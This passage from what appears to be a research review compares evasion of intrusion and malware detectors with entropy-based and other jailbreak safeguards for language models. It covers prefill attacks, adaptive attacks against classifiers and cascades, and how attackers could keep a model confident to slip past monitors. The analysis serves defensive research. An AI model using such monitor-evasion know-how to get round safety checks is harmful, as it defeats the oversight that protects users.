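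Wagner and Soto trained pH on two days of downloads from a file server and confirmed that it detected a published attack on that server. They then wrote a program to search for a version of the attack that contained only familiar runs of calls. No such version existed with the attack's original actions. After they replaced some of those actions with others that would also do serious damage, the search succeeded within a few hours. The new version contained no unfamiliar runs, so pH would have missed it at any threshold.

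This was a small study, with one attack, one program and one detector. Wagner and Soto checked the disguised sequence against a database of normal behaviour but didn't run it as a live attack. They say their results show that a risk exists, but not how large it is. The detector did force the attacker to give up part of the original plan. An uncertainty gate might likewise prevent some harmful answers but not others.

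The attack was possible partly because pH ignored the details of each call. It could detect that a program opened a file, but not which file. Similarly, entropy doesn't measure what words mean.

In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006), Fogla, Sharif and colleagues tried the same idea on PAYL, a detector that, like an uncertainty gate, reduces its input to a number. PAYL learns how often each possible byte value appears in normal packets and scores each new packet by its distance from that profile. The researchers trained it on 14 days of web traffic, or about 4.4 million packets. They first tried an existing tool that varies an attack's appearance each time to evade signature-based detection. The resulting attacks still looked unlike normal traffic, and PAYL caught all of them with a suitable threshold.

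The researchers then disguised the attack so that its byte frequencies matched normal traffic. The attacker needed only 8 to 40 normal packets to estimate the profile well enough. The disguised attack got through even when the threshold was strict enough to flag 10% of normal packets, but it needed more packets when the threshold was stricter. With 730-byte packets, it needed two at a false alarm rate of 0.01% and five at 10%.

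A more detailed profile, based on pairs of bytes, was only slightly better. It gave higher scores to both the disguised attacks and normal traffic, so the threshold had to rise too. The same problem could arise if the designer of an uncertainty gate replaced average entropy with a more elaborate measure.

Fogla and colleagues assume an attacker who knows which detector is in use and already controls a machine that communicates with the target. They also note that detectors that analyse the structure of the code might have caught the same attack.

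Fogla and Lee (2006) proved that finding the best possible disguise is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. But they also showed how to use existing solvers to find near-optimal disguises. An attacker only needs a disguise that scores below the threshold, so the theoretical difficulty of finding the best one offers little protection.

### Files with suspiciously high entropy

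Antivirus tools have used entropy itself as a warning sign. Malware authors often *pack* a program, meaning they compress or encrypt its code and add a short routine that restores the code when the program runs. This hides the code from tools that inspect the file without running it. Some legitimate developers pack their software too, to protect it from copying or analysis.

Compressed and encrypted data look almost random, so a program can search for packing by measuring *byte entropy*:

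$$H = -\sum_{b=0}^{255} p_b \log_2 p_b,$$

where *p_b* is the share of bytes in the file that have the value *b*. The maximum is 8 bits, when all 256 values are equally common. According to Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem*, English text averages about 4.7 bits and machine code typically scores between 5 and 7. Common tools treat a file as packed if its entropy exceeds 7.

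This worked well at first, and one group reported 99% accuracy from measuring each section of a file separately. Malware authors then began to keep the entropy low. By 2012, researchers had found samples of the Zeus family that padded their encrypted data with repeated bytes. Other malware used such weak encryption that the byte frequencies barely changed. The formula can't detect some of these disguises, because swapping byte values for one another leaves the entropy unchanged.

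To measure how common this had become, Mantovani and colleagues collected 50,000 malicious Windows programs from 2013 to 2019 in which every section had an entropy below 7. They ran each program in a virtual machine for up to 40 minutes and recorded whether it executed code it had written into memory, as a program does when it unpacks itself. Of the 46,295 that ran properly, 31.5% were packed in a way that kept the entropy low. In a separate set of 476 programs from targeted hacking campaigns, the share was 15%.

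Another 11.6% of the main sample did contain high-entropy data, but in gaps between the sections, which the usual checks don't cover. A gate that checks only the first ten tokens of an answer leaves much more unchecked.

Mantovani and colleagues found that 31.5% of the low-entropy malware in their sample was packed. An entropy detector's miss rate is a different figure, the share of packed malware that has low entropy. It can't be calculated from their data because they left high-entropy files out of the sample. The result does show that a low entropy score is poor evidence that a file isn't packed.

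Other ways of inspecting the file didn't solve the problem. The signature checks in two widely used tools flagged unpacked programs more often than packed ones. Mantovani and colleagues then trained three kinds of classifier on all the features that 15 earlier studies had proposed. The classifiers missed 12% to 33% of the packed programs. The kind with the lowest false alarm rate, about 0.2%, missed more than a quarter. Removing every feature based on entropy hardly changed the results, so entropy was nearly useless on these files.

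### A million requests

A detector can also fail without anyone trying to evade it, simply because attacks are rare. Let *b* be the share of events that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}.$$

Axelsson considered a small computer installation that produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions a day. He assumed that each intrusion affects about ten records and treated every ten records as one event, so two in 100,000 events are intrusions. If the detector catches both intrusions and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless events, 66% of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real.

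Suppose a chatbot service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them attacks, and an uncertainty gate catches every attack. At a false alarm rate of 25%, which SENTRY's threshold implies, the gate also flags 249,750 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so only 0.4% of its alarms are real. The table shows how this changes at other false alarm rates.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms, if the gate catches all attacks | Real alarms, if it catches half |
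|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 249,750 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 49,950 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 91% | 83% |

Detecting all attacks instead of half of them at most doubles the share of alarms that are real, while cutting the false alarm rate from 25% to 1% multiplies that share by more than 20. Axelsson therefore concludes that the limiting factor for an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms, rather than its ability to recognise attacks. The anomaly detectors he reviewed had false alarm rates at least ten times higher than his scenario allows. However, he had few published results to draw on, and he adds that nobody had proved such low rates unattainable.

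The calculation also depends on what counts as one event. Suppose a gate checks every token in a 300-token answer and has a false alarm rate of 0.1% per token. If the errors are independent, it will interrupt about 26% of harmless answers. Reporting the rate per token can therefore make a gate look far less intrusive than it is.

Axelsson was worried about the person who has to respond to an alarm. He cites studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most would have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. He also cites an observation from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

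If an uncertainty gate's alarms only insert a safety reminder or call another program, there may be no human reviewer for false alarms to tire out. But a developer who gets too many complaints about false alarms will probably raise the threshold, which lets more attacks through.

### Why anomaly detection disappointed

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors based on machine learning, but few organisations relied on them. Sommer and Paxson (2010) tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World*. They argue that anomaly detectors must find things unlike any of their training examples, while machine learning is better at finding things similar to those examples.

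They also compare intrusion detection with tasks where machine learning had succeeded, such as recommending products. A shop loses little by recommending a book the customer doesn't want, but in intrusion detection a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Normal network traffic is also extremely varied, so most unusual events are harmless. Good test data are scarce, which makes it hard to predict how a detector will perform.

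Sommer and Paxson call another difficulty the *semantic gap*. An anomaly detector reports that something is unusual, but the operator needs to know what it means. An operator who sees a high token entropy score likewise still has to work out what it means.

Developers of language models have an advantage over developers of intrusion detection systems because they can generate as many ordinary answers as they like for calibration and have large public collections of jailbreaks. This data should make false alarm rates easier to estimate before a gate goes into service, but it doesn't help much with attacks that nobody has written yet.

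Sommer and Paxson still see a role for machine learning in security, but they recommend choosing a narrow target and understanding why the chosen features should distinguish attacks from normal activity. For an uncertainty gate, that would mean explaining why a particular kind of harmful answer should make the model uncertain, and then measuring whether it does.

### Packets, files and predictions

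The most general lesson, which applies to language models with little change, is that unusual activity is often harmless and attacks can look normal. An attacker who knows what a detector measures can also aim for its normal range. The detectors in these studies measured quite different things, including system calls, byte frequencies and byte entropy, but an attacker who understood any one of them could imitate normal activity without much difficulty.

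Although both measures are called "entropy", they differ in a way that weakens the comparison with packed files. Byte entropy depends only on how often each byte occurs in a file, so it is the same on every computer. Token entropy is calculated from a model's predictions, so the same sentence can be predictable for one model but not another, or after one prompt but not another.

Malware authors also have much more control. They write the file themselves and can rearrange its bytes however they like, as long as the program can restore the harmful code intact after the inspection. Wagner and Soto similarly assume that the attacker has already taken over the program and can choose which calls it makes.

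An attacker usually controls only a language model's prompt, so the model's confidence may be harder to control than a network packet. How much harder is an open question that can't be answered from the history of intrusion detection.

In another respect, the language model's defender is worse off. Both pH and PAYL flagged undisguised attacks as abnormal, so attackers had to work to hide them. But some harmful answers, including many of Vicuna's in the SENTRY tests, already have low uncertainty, so an attacker may not need a disguise.

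### What defenders learned to do

Fogla and colleagues suggest using several models of normal activity based on independent features, so that an attacker has to satisfy all or most of them. The benefit depends on how the system combines their results. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of attacks and flag 5% of harmless events, with independent errors. If an alarm from either one is enough, they miss 4% of attacks but flag 9.75% of harmless events. If both have to agree, they flag 0.25% of harmless events but miss 36% of attacks.

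When an uncertainty gate calls a second checker, the system raises an alarm only if both flag the request. In the example of a million requests, suppose the checker catches 95% of the attacks that reach it and flags 1% of the harmless requests. After both stages, there are 950 real alarms and about 2,500 false ones, so 28% of alarms are real, compared with 0.4% for the gate alone. The checker also runs on only a quarter of the traffic. But attacks that the gate misses never reach the checker, so if the gate catches only half the attacks, even a perfect checker can't stop the other half.

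Independence is harder to achieve than these calculations suggest. Mantovani and colleagues trained classifiers on combined features from 15 studies, but the classifiers still missed many packed programs. All the features came from examining the file without running it, so a good disguise could defeat many of them at once. Adding a second uncertainty score to a gate could have the same weakness, especially if both scores come from the same token probabilities.

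Fogla and colleagues also suggest having the detector make a random choice that the attacker doesn't know, such as which pairs of bytes to compare. They report promising preliminary results but leave a full test to later work. Similarly, a gate could choose at random which stretch of the answer to score. This would stop an attacker from concentrating on the first ten tokens, but it wouldn't help if the model is confident throughout the answer.

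Defenders also learned to check both how an event looks and what it does. Ptacek and Newsham conclude that a network monitor needs a second source of information about which packets the target accepted. Wagner and Soto recommend recording the details of each system call and whether it succeeded. Mantovani and colleagues identified packed programs by running them, after inspection of the files had proved unreliable.

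Such checks are slower and can also fail. Mantovani and colleagues had to discard 3,705 programs that did too little while running to be classified, perhaps because some crashed or detected the virtual machine. For a language model that acts through tools, the equivalent is to examine each action before it takes effect. Harm from a written answer comes later, when someone uses it, so the nearest equivalent is to judge what the finished text would enable a reader to do, however confident the model was when writing it.

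## Defence experiments: safeguards that still act when the model is confident

Safeguards that trigger only when the model is uncertain miss harmful outputs that it produces confidently. Some researchers have therefore built a safeguard that triggers on confidence instead, and others have built safeguards that ignore the model's uncertainty about its next word.

### SafeRemind: a gate on low entropy

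SafeRemind, from Kim and colleagues, is a defence for reasoning models. To find out when to intervene, they gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 100 harmful requests and got 87 usable responses. They had GPT-4.1 label each paragraph of the reasoning as harmful, safe, neutral or self-questioning. In a self-questioning paragraph, the model asks itself whether the request is acceptable. These made up about 15% of the paragraphs in responses that ended safely and 4% in those that ended harmfully.

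The entropy just before a paragraph averaged 1.296 for self-questioning, 1.451 for harmful, 1.482 for safe and 1.549 for neutral paragraphs. Kim and colleagues conclude that models question themselves after settling on a line of reasoning, not when they are in doubt. SafeRemind imitates this by adding a question at confident points:

1. The model writes its reasoning until the end of a paragraph.
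2. A program computes the entropy of the next token.
3. If the entropy is below 0.5 and the program hasn't intervened yet, it inserts a fixed reminder. The reminder asks whether the request might be harmful and lists kinds of harm the model must not help with.
4. The model continues reasoning from there and then answers.

The model does not have to be nearly certain for this to happen. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of about 0.50 nats.

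The evidence for the timing is thin. The difference between self-questioning paragraphs and the others is about 0.18 and only moderately significant (*p* = 0.032), and it is based on 92 self-questioning paragraphs from one model. Harmful and safe paragraphs follow almost the same entropy, so a low value doesn't identify harm. Kim and colleagues instead treat it as a sign that the model has committed itself to a path, whether safe or not.

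The defence still raised the share of safe responses by 21.5 to 45.5 percentage points across two models and four sets of harmful requests. The largest gain was from 45.0% to 90.5%. The table compares the defence with reminders that are always present, using the 7-billion-parameter model. The harmless requests in the table are ones that sound alarming.

| Reminder | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
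|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| SafeRemind | 90% | 19.2% | 86.2% |
| Always, in the prompt | 86% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Always, in the reasoning | 100% | 31.6% | 79.6% |

A permanent reminder in the reasoning left no unsafe responses, while SafeRemind left 10 out of 100. In at least some of those ten, the reminder probably came too late or not at all. SafeRemind preserved most of the model's mathematical ability and caused fewer needless refusals than the permanent reminder, though still more than four times as many as with no reminder. Kim and colleagues report that the model now avoids some factual questions, such as what kind of drug crack is. Allowing up to four reminders raised the share of safe responses to 97% and the rate of needless refusals to 24.4%.

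SafeRemind also did well against four published attacks, with 88% to 97% of responses safe, compared with 44% to 68% without it, but these attacks are a weak test. The undefended model responded safely to only 53% of the requests with no attack, and three of the four attacks made it safer, at 57%, 62% and 68%. Kim and colleagues also prepared the attack prompts against the model without SafeRemind, so the attacks were fixed and not adapted to the defence.

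In principle, attackers could still evade a gate that triggers only at low entropy. Harmful reasoning would get through if the model were uncertain at every paragraph break, so an adaptive attacker would try to raise its uncertainty. That may be easier than lowering it, since jailbreak-style alterations raised uncertainty in the tests by Biéchy and colleagues, although on harmless questions.

The new gap may be fairly small, because the reminder is triggered if the model is confident at even one paragraph break. The harmful responses in the first experiment had about 14 paragraphs of reasoning on average. If each break had an independent 20% chance of falling below the threshold, the gate would trigger in about 96% of them. A gate that triggers this often is close to a permanent reminder, so distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones would depend mostly on how the model reacts to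 the reminder. On 500 mathematics problems, the model never refused.

### Asking the model again partway through

Chat software marks the start of each assistant turn with a few special tokens, called the *assistant header*. Safety-trained models have learned to refuse directly after it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) uses this by inserting the header again in the middle of an answer.

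This defence has two versions. In one, a program copies the conversation at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the program stops the real answer. In the other, a linear classifier uses the model's internal state at the inserted header to classify the answer so far as harmful or harmless, without generating any text. Both versions run on a schedule, so an attacker can't avoid a check by keeping the model confident.

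The main test was a *deep prefill*, in which the researchers supply hundreds of tokens of a harmful answer. After 500 tokens, the undefended Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four sets of requests. The refusal rate rose to between 79% and 94% with the copied conversation, and to at least 99.7% with the classifier. The copied conversation works without access to a model's internal state. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens without this defence, but was over 95% after 500 tokens with it.

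The classifier also cut the success rate of four published jailbreaks on Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to 2%. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless requests that sound alarming. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, while a separate guard model needs almost 500 milliseconds to read 10,000 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the protection by training the model on harmful answers, but the classifier still stopped about 90% of prefilled attacks on Gemma. However, none of the attacks in their main experiments targeted the classifier itself. An attacker with the weights could search for text that lowers the classifier's score, because the classifier is a smooth function of the model's internal state. The older detectors that failed against adaptive attacks in MTK's tests shared this property.

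### Holding on to the first reaction

*J-Anchor* starts from a measurement of how a model's internal states change during a prefill. The researchers translated these states into scores for words, and tracked one signal for refusal words ("sorry", "cannot") and another for harm words ("illegal", "dangerous"). Both signals weakened as the prefill went on, but by its end only the refusal signal had fallen to the level of harmless conversations. A prefilled model therefore seems to retain some recognition that the text is harmful after it has lost the tendency to refuse.

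The defence reads both signals at the assistant header, before any supplied words. With *z_R* for the refusal score and *z_H* for the harm score, measured in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, it sets a target:

$$z^{\star} = \rho\,\max(z_R, z_H).$$

The strength *ρ* is 2 or 3, depending on the model. Suppose *z_R* is 2.0, *z_H* is 1.5 and *ρ* is 3. The target is then 6.0, and if the refusal score drops to 0.5 during the prefill, the program adds a correction proportional to the gap of 5.5. The program applies these corrections while the model reads the supplied text and, under a slightly stricter condition, while the model writes.

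The study also retested the classifier from *Any-Depth Alignment*. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded after a 500-token prefill on one set of harmful requests. The last two columns show how often each defended model refused harmless requests, according to two judges.

| Model | Attacks succeed, no defence | With Any-Depth classifier | With J-Anchor | Harmless refused, Any-Depth (judge 1 / judge 2) | Harmless refused, J-Anchor (judge 1 / judge 2) |
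|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8.4% / 6.8% | 7.6% / 7.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 92.3% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 60.4% / 12.8% | 16.0% / 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% / 4.8% | 6.4% / 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% | 21.2% / 3.2% | 5.6% / 5.2% |

Both defences stop most deep prefills. J-Anchor refuses fewer harmless requests than the classifier on all four models according to the first judge, but more on all four according to the second. One possible reason is that the classifier cuts answers off partway, and judges may disagree about whether a helpful but unfinished answer is a refusal. The mathematics results suggest that the classifier does wrongly interrupt some harmless answers. With the classifier, Qwen3.5-4B's score on one set of problems fell from 92% to 80%, although Llama's scores did not change.

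J-Anchor acts only when the refusal or harm signal at the header is clearly above the average for harmless prompts. This condition doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but a request that seems harmless at the header gets no protection. A prefill leaves the request in plain words, which makes the signal easy to detect. The experiments don't include jailbreaks that disguise the request or attacks designed to keep the signals low.

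In a control experiment, the researchers pushed the internal state in random directions instead of towards refusal. On three models, 34.5% to 49.5% of attacks with a short prefill still succeeded. On Gemma, however, random pushes lowered the success rate to 0.3%, almost as far as J-Anchor did, so restoring refusal may not be what stops the attacks on that model.

### Training several ways to refuse

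*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* describes refusal in current models as fail-open, a term Ptacek and Newsham used for network monitors. Refusal in many models depends heavily on a single *refusal direction*, a pattern in the model's internal state, and removing it makes the model comply. All six jailbreaks in the study weakened this pattern.

The defence trains the model in ten rounds. Each round finds a direction that the model currently relies on to refuse, removes it along with all those found earlier, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without them. A second objective keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to what they were before training. After training, one 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 1% of harmful requests even with all ten directions removed.

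This defence has no trigger, so making the model confident does not stop it from acting. Averaged over five models, the six jailbreaks succeeded 1.6% of the time, compared with about 28% without the defence. Three of the six were automated searches run against each defended model, so this is one of the few defences here to have been tested against adaptive attacks. None of the three succeeded more than 4% of the time on any model. Repeated sampling, with 7,200 random variations of each prompt, was more effective. It succeeded 14% of the time on one model and 12% on another, down from 98% and 82% without the defence.

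Prefilling was a partial exception. Across the five models and prefills of 5 to 25 tokens, the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three defended models stayed at or below 5.5%, but prefilling succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on the defended Llama3-8B, which accounts for about 17 of the 21.7 points. Llama3-8B also had the lowest attack success rate on the six jailbreaks (0.5%), so good results against jailbreak prompts do not guarantee protection against prefilling.

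The training increased needless refusals in some models. Llama2-7B went from answering 72% of harmless prompts that sound alarming to answering 46%, while Qwen2.5-14B went from 94% to 96%.

### Monitoring every token

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, watch a model's internal states while it writes. They first record the states produced by 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. For each new token, a program measures how far the internal state *h_t* lies from the centre of each group:

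$$r_t = d_{\text{harmless}}(h_t) - d_{\text{harmful}}(h_t).$$

A distance of 9 from the harmless centre and 4 from the harmful one gives a score of 5, which is suspicious. The program averages the scores over eight layers and the last eight tokens, then smooths the average over time. If the smoothed score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a language model judges the request and the partial answer. The program ends the answer if the judge finds it unsafe. Otherwise, it resets the score and lets the answer continue.

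Twelve published attacks succeeded 52% to 75% of the time on four undefended models, and 2% to 10% of the time on the same models with TrajGuard. On a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model, the success rate fell from 75% to 5%. SENTRY had missed confident answers from the same model family. TrajGuard usually raised an alarm after 18 to 33 tokens, but took about 86 for an attack that wraps the request in nested stories. SENTRY measures only ten tokens, so it would have stopped before most of these alarms.

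Some of the remaining failures came from the judge, not the monitor. Liu and colleagues normally use the target model as its own judge. When they used a guard model trained on examples of two difficult attacks as the judge instead, the success rate of the nested-story attack on Vicuna fell from 16% to 0%. Since nothing else had changed, the monitor must already have flagged the answers that the original judge let through.

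It is less clear whether the internal state of ordinary answer tokens is a dependable signal. Liu and colleagues find that it drifts steadily towards the harmful group. But in *Any-Depth Alignment*, the state at the latest answer token became harder to classify as the answer went on, and only the inserted header gave a clear reading. TrajGuard's averaging over tokens and layers may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who optimises the internal states to avoid detection, which they call an open challenge.

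### Checking at random moments

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a warning after a harmful answer. Their method, SafeProbing, tests for that tendency before the answer is finished. At a random 20% of tokens, a program takes a copy of the text so far, adds "Note that this is" and measures the average surprise of the continuation "illegal and unethical":

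$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(d_i \mid \text{text so far}, d_{<i}),$$

where *d*₁ to *d_n* are the tokens of the continuation. If *L* falls below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.14 or more, the program stops the answer and refuses.

Like SENTRY, this defence measures the model's surprise, but at a verdict on the answer rather than at the answer's words. A model can be certain of its next word and still assign the verdict a high probability, so confidence in the harmful text doesn't by itself hide that text from the check.

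SafeProbing uses a lightly retrained copy of the model for probing, while the original model writes the answer. Across seven published jailbreaks, it raised the share of safe responses from 31.0% to 95.1% on a Qwen model and from 12.3% to 98.2% on a Mistral model with weaker safety training. Out of 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, it wrongly refused 18 on the Qwen model and 11 on the Mistral model. Even without retraining, the method stopped most of the attacks.

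Checking during the answer worked much better than checking once at the end. On one of the attacks against Qwen, 28.8% of responses were safe with a single check at the end, compared with 93.1% when the program checked 5% of tokens and 96.0% when it checked 20%. Random timing works well here because a long answer gives many chances to detect harm. If the harmful part takes up 40 tokens, checking a random 5% of tokens has about an 87% chance of hitting it at least once. An attacker also can't know in advance which tokens the program will check, a benefit Fogla and colleagues hoped to get from randomness in intrusion detection. But an attacker could still look for harmful answers that the model doesn't classify as illegal or unethical at any point, and the main experiments by Zhao and colleagues don't include such an attack.

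### Cascades: uncertain or suspicious?

Running a strong checker on everything takes a lot of computation, so a service can run a lighter classifier first. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes such a cascade. The first stage is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the internal state of the model in use. The system consults a language model only when the probe is uncertain. The findings informed probes that Google DeepMind has deployed against the misuse of Gemini for cyberattacks.

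A cascade of a probe and Gemini Flash, a smaller and cheaper Gemini model, made better predictions than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. If every case costs about the same for Flash to read, Flash read at most 2% of them. In another comparison, the cascade used the language model less than 10% of the time and still missed fewer harmful cases than the language model did alone, presumably because the probe caught some that the language model would have missed.

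As in SafeThinker, the uncertainty is about whether text is harmful rather than which word comes next. The cascade therefore avoids the main weakness of an entropy gate, but it has a similar one, because harmful text gets through if the probe is confident that the text is harmless.

TrajGuard escalates on suspicion of harm rather than on uncertainty. If a first classifier estimates the probability of harm, an uncertainty rule might allow anything below 0.2, block anything above 0.8 and send the rest to a stronger checker. A suspicion rule would send everything above 0.2 to that checker.

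| First classifier's estimate | Uncertainty rule | Suspicion rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Allows the text | Allows the text |
| 0.50 | Calls the strong checker | Calls the strong checker |
| 0.95 | Blocks the text | Calls the strong checker |

The rules differ only in how they treat texts with high scores. The suspicion rule sends these texts to the strong checker, which takes more compute but gives a harmless text that scores 0.95 a chance to get through. The uncertainty rule blocks that text, along with any high-scoring harmful text that the strong checker would have missed. Both rules let through a harmful text that scores 0.05, however good the strong checker is.

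An attacker thus has to defeat only the first classifier, but by enough that the system never runs the second check. If an adaptive attack pushes the scores of 70% of harmful texts below 0.2, the cascade misses at least 70% of harmful texts. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on an Anthropic classifier suggests that a determined attacker can find such texts, though a provider might notice the hundreds of thousands of queries involved.

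### What each trigger costs and misses

TrajGuard's tests directly compared regular checks with triggered ones. Without the monitor, calling the judge every 40 tokens added about 750 milliseconds to an answer of up to 128 tokens. Calling the judge only when the monitor triggered it added about 190 milliseconds, and both versions raised the false alarm rate by 1 percentage point. The monitor alone added less than a millisecond but raised the false alarm rate by 18.4 points. On ordinary requests, the combined system called the judge an average of 0.06 times per answer.

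This worked example compares the remaining gaps, using the earlier service with a million requests, 1,000 of them attacks. As before, an entropy gate triggers on 25% of harmless answers, and a strong checker catches 95% of the attacks it reads and flags 1% of harmless answers. We also assume that a lightweight classifier flags 80% of attacks and 5% of harmless answers, independently of the gate. The last two columns show how many attacks the system stops if the gate triggers on half of them, and how many it stops if the attackers keep the model confident every time.

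| When the strong checker runs | Answers it reads | Harmless answers blocked | Attacks stopped, half confident | Attacks stopped, all confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1,000,000 | 9,990 | 950 | 950 |
| Entropy gate triggers | 250,000 | 2,498 | 475 | 0 |
| Gate triggers, plus a random 5% of the rest | 288,000 | 2,872 | 499 | 48 |
| Gate or cheap classifier triggers | 288,000 | 2,872 | 855 | 760 |
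| Cheap classifier triggers | 51,000 | 500 | 760 | 760 |

Adding random checks or the lightweight classifier to the entropy gate results in the same number of extra checks, but the classifier stops far more attacks because it directs those checks at the answers that need them. The classifier also works well alone. Adding the entropy gate to it stops at most 95 more attacks and requires 237,000 more checks. The always-on checker leaves the smallest gap, but it blocks 20 times as many harmless answers as the same checker does when it runs only on answers the classifier flags.

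These results depend on the assumed 80%, which an adaptive attack could lower. The errors may also be less independent than assumed in the table, especially if the low-compute classifier is a probe that reads the same model's internal state.

Random checks look weak in the table because each attack counts only once. They are more useful against someone who keeps using a method that works. If the system checks a random 5% of confident answers and the checker catches 95% of the harmful ones it reads, each harmful answer has a 4.75% chance of being caught. An attacker who needs only one answer would therefore usually get it, but the provider has about a 62% chance of catching at least one of 20 such answers, and about a 91% chance with 50. The provider can also use the checks to estimate how much harmful text the gate misses, which it can't do from the gate's own alarms.
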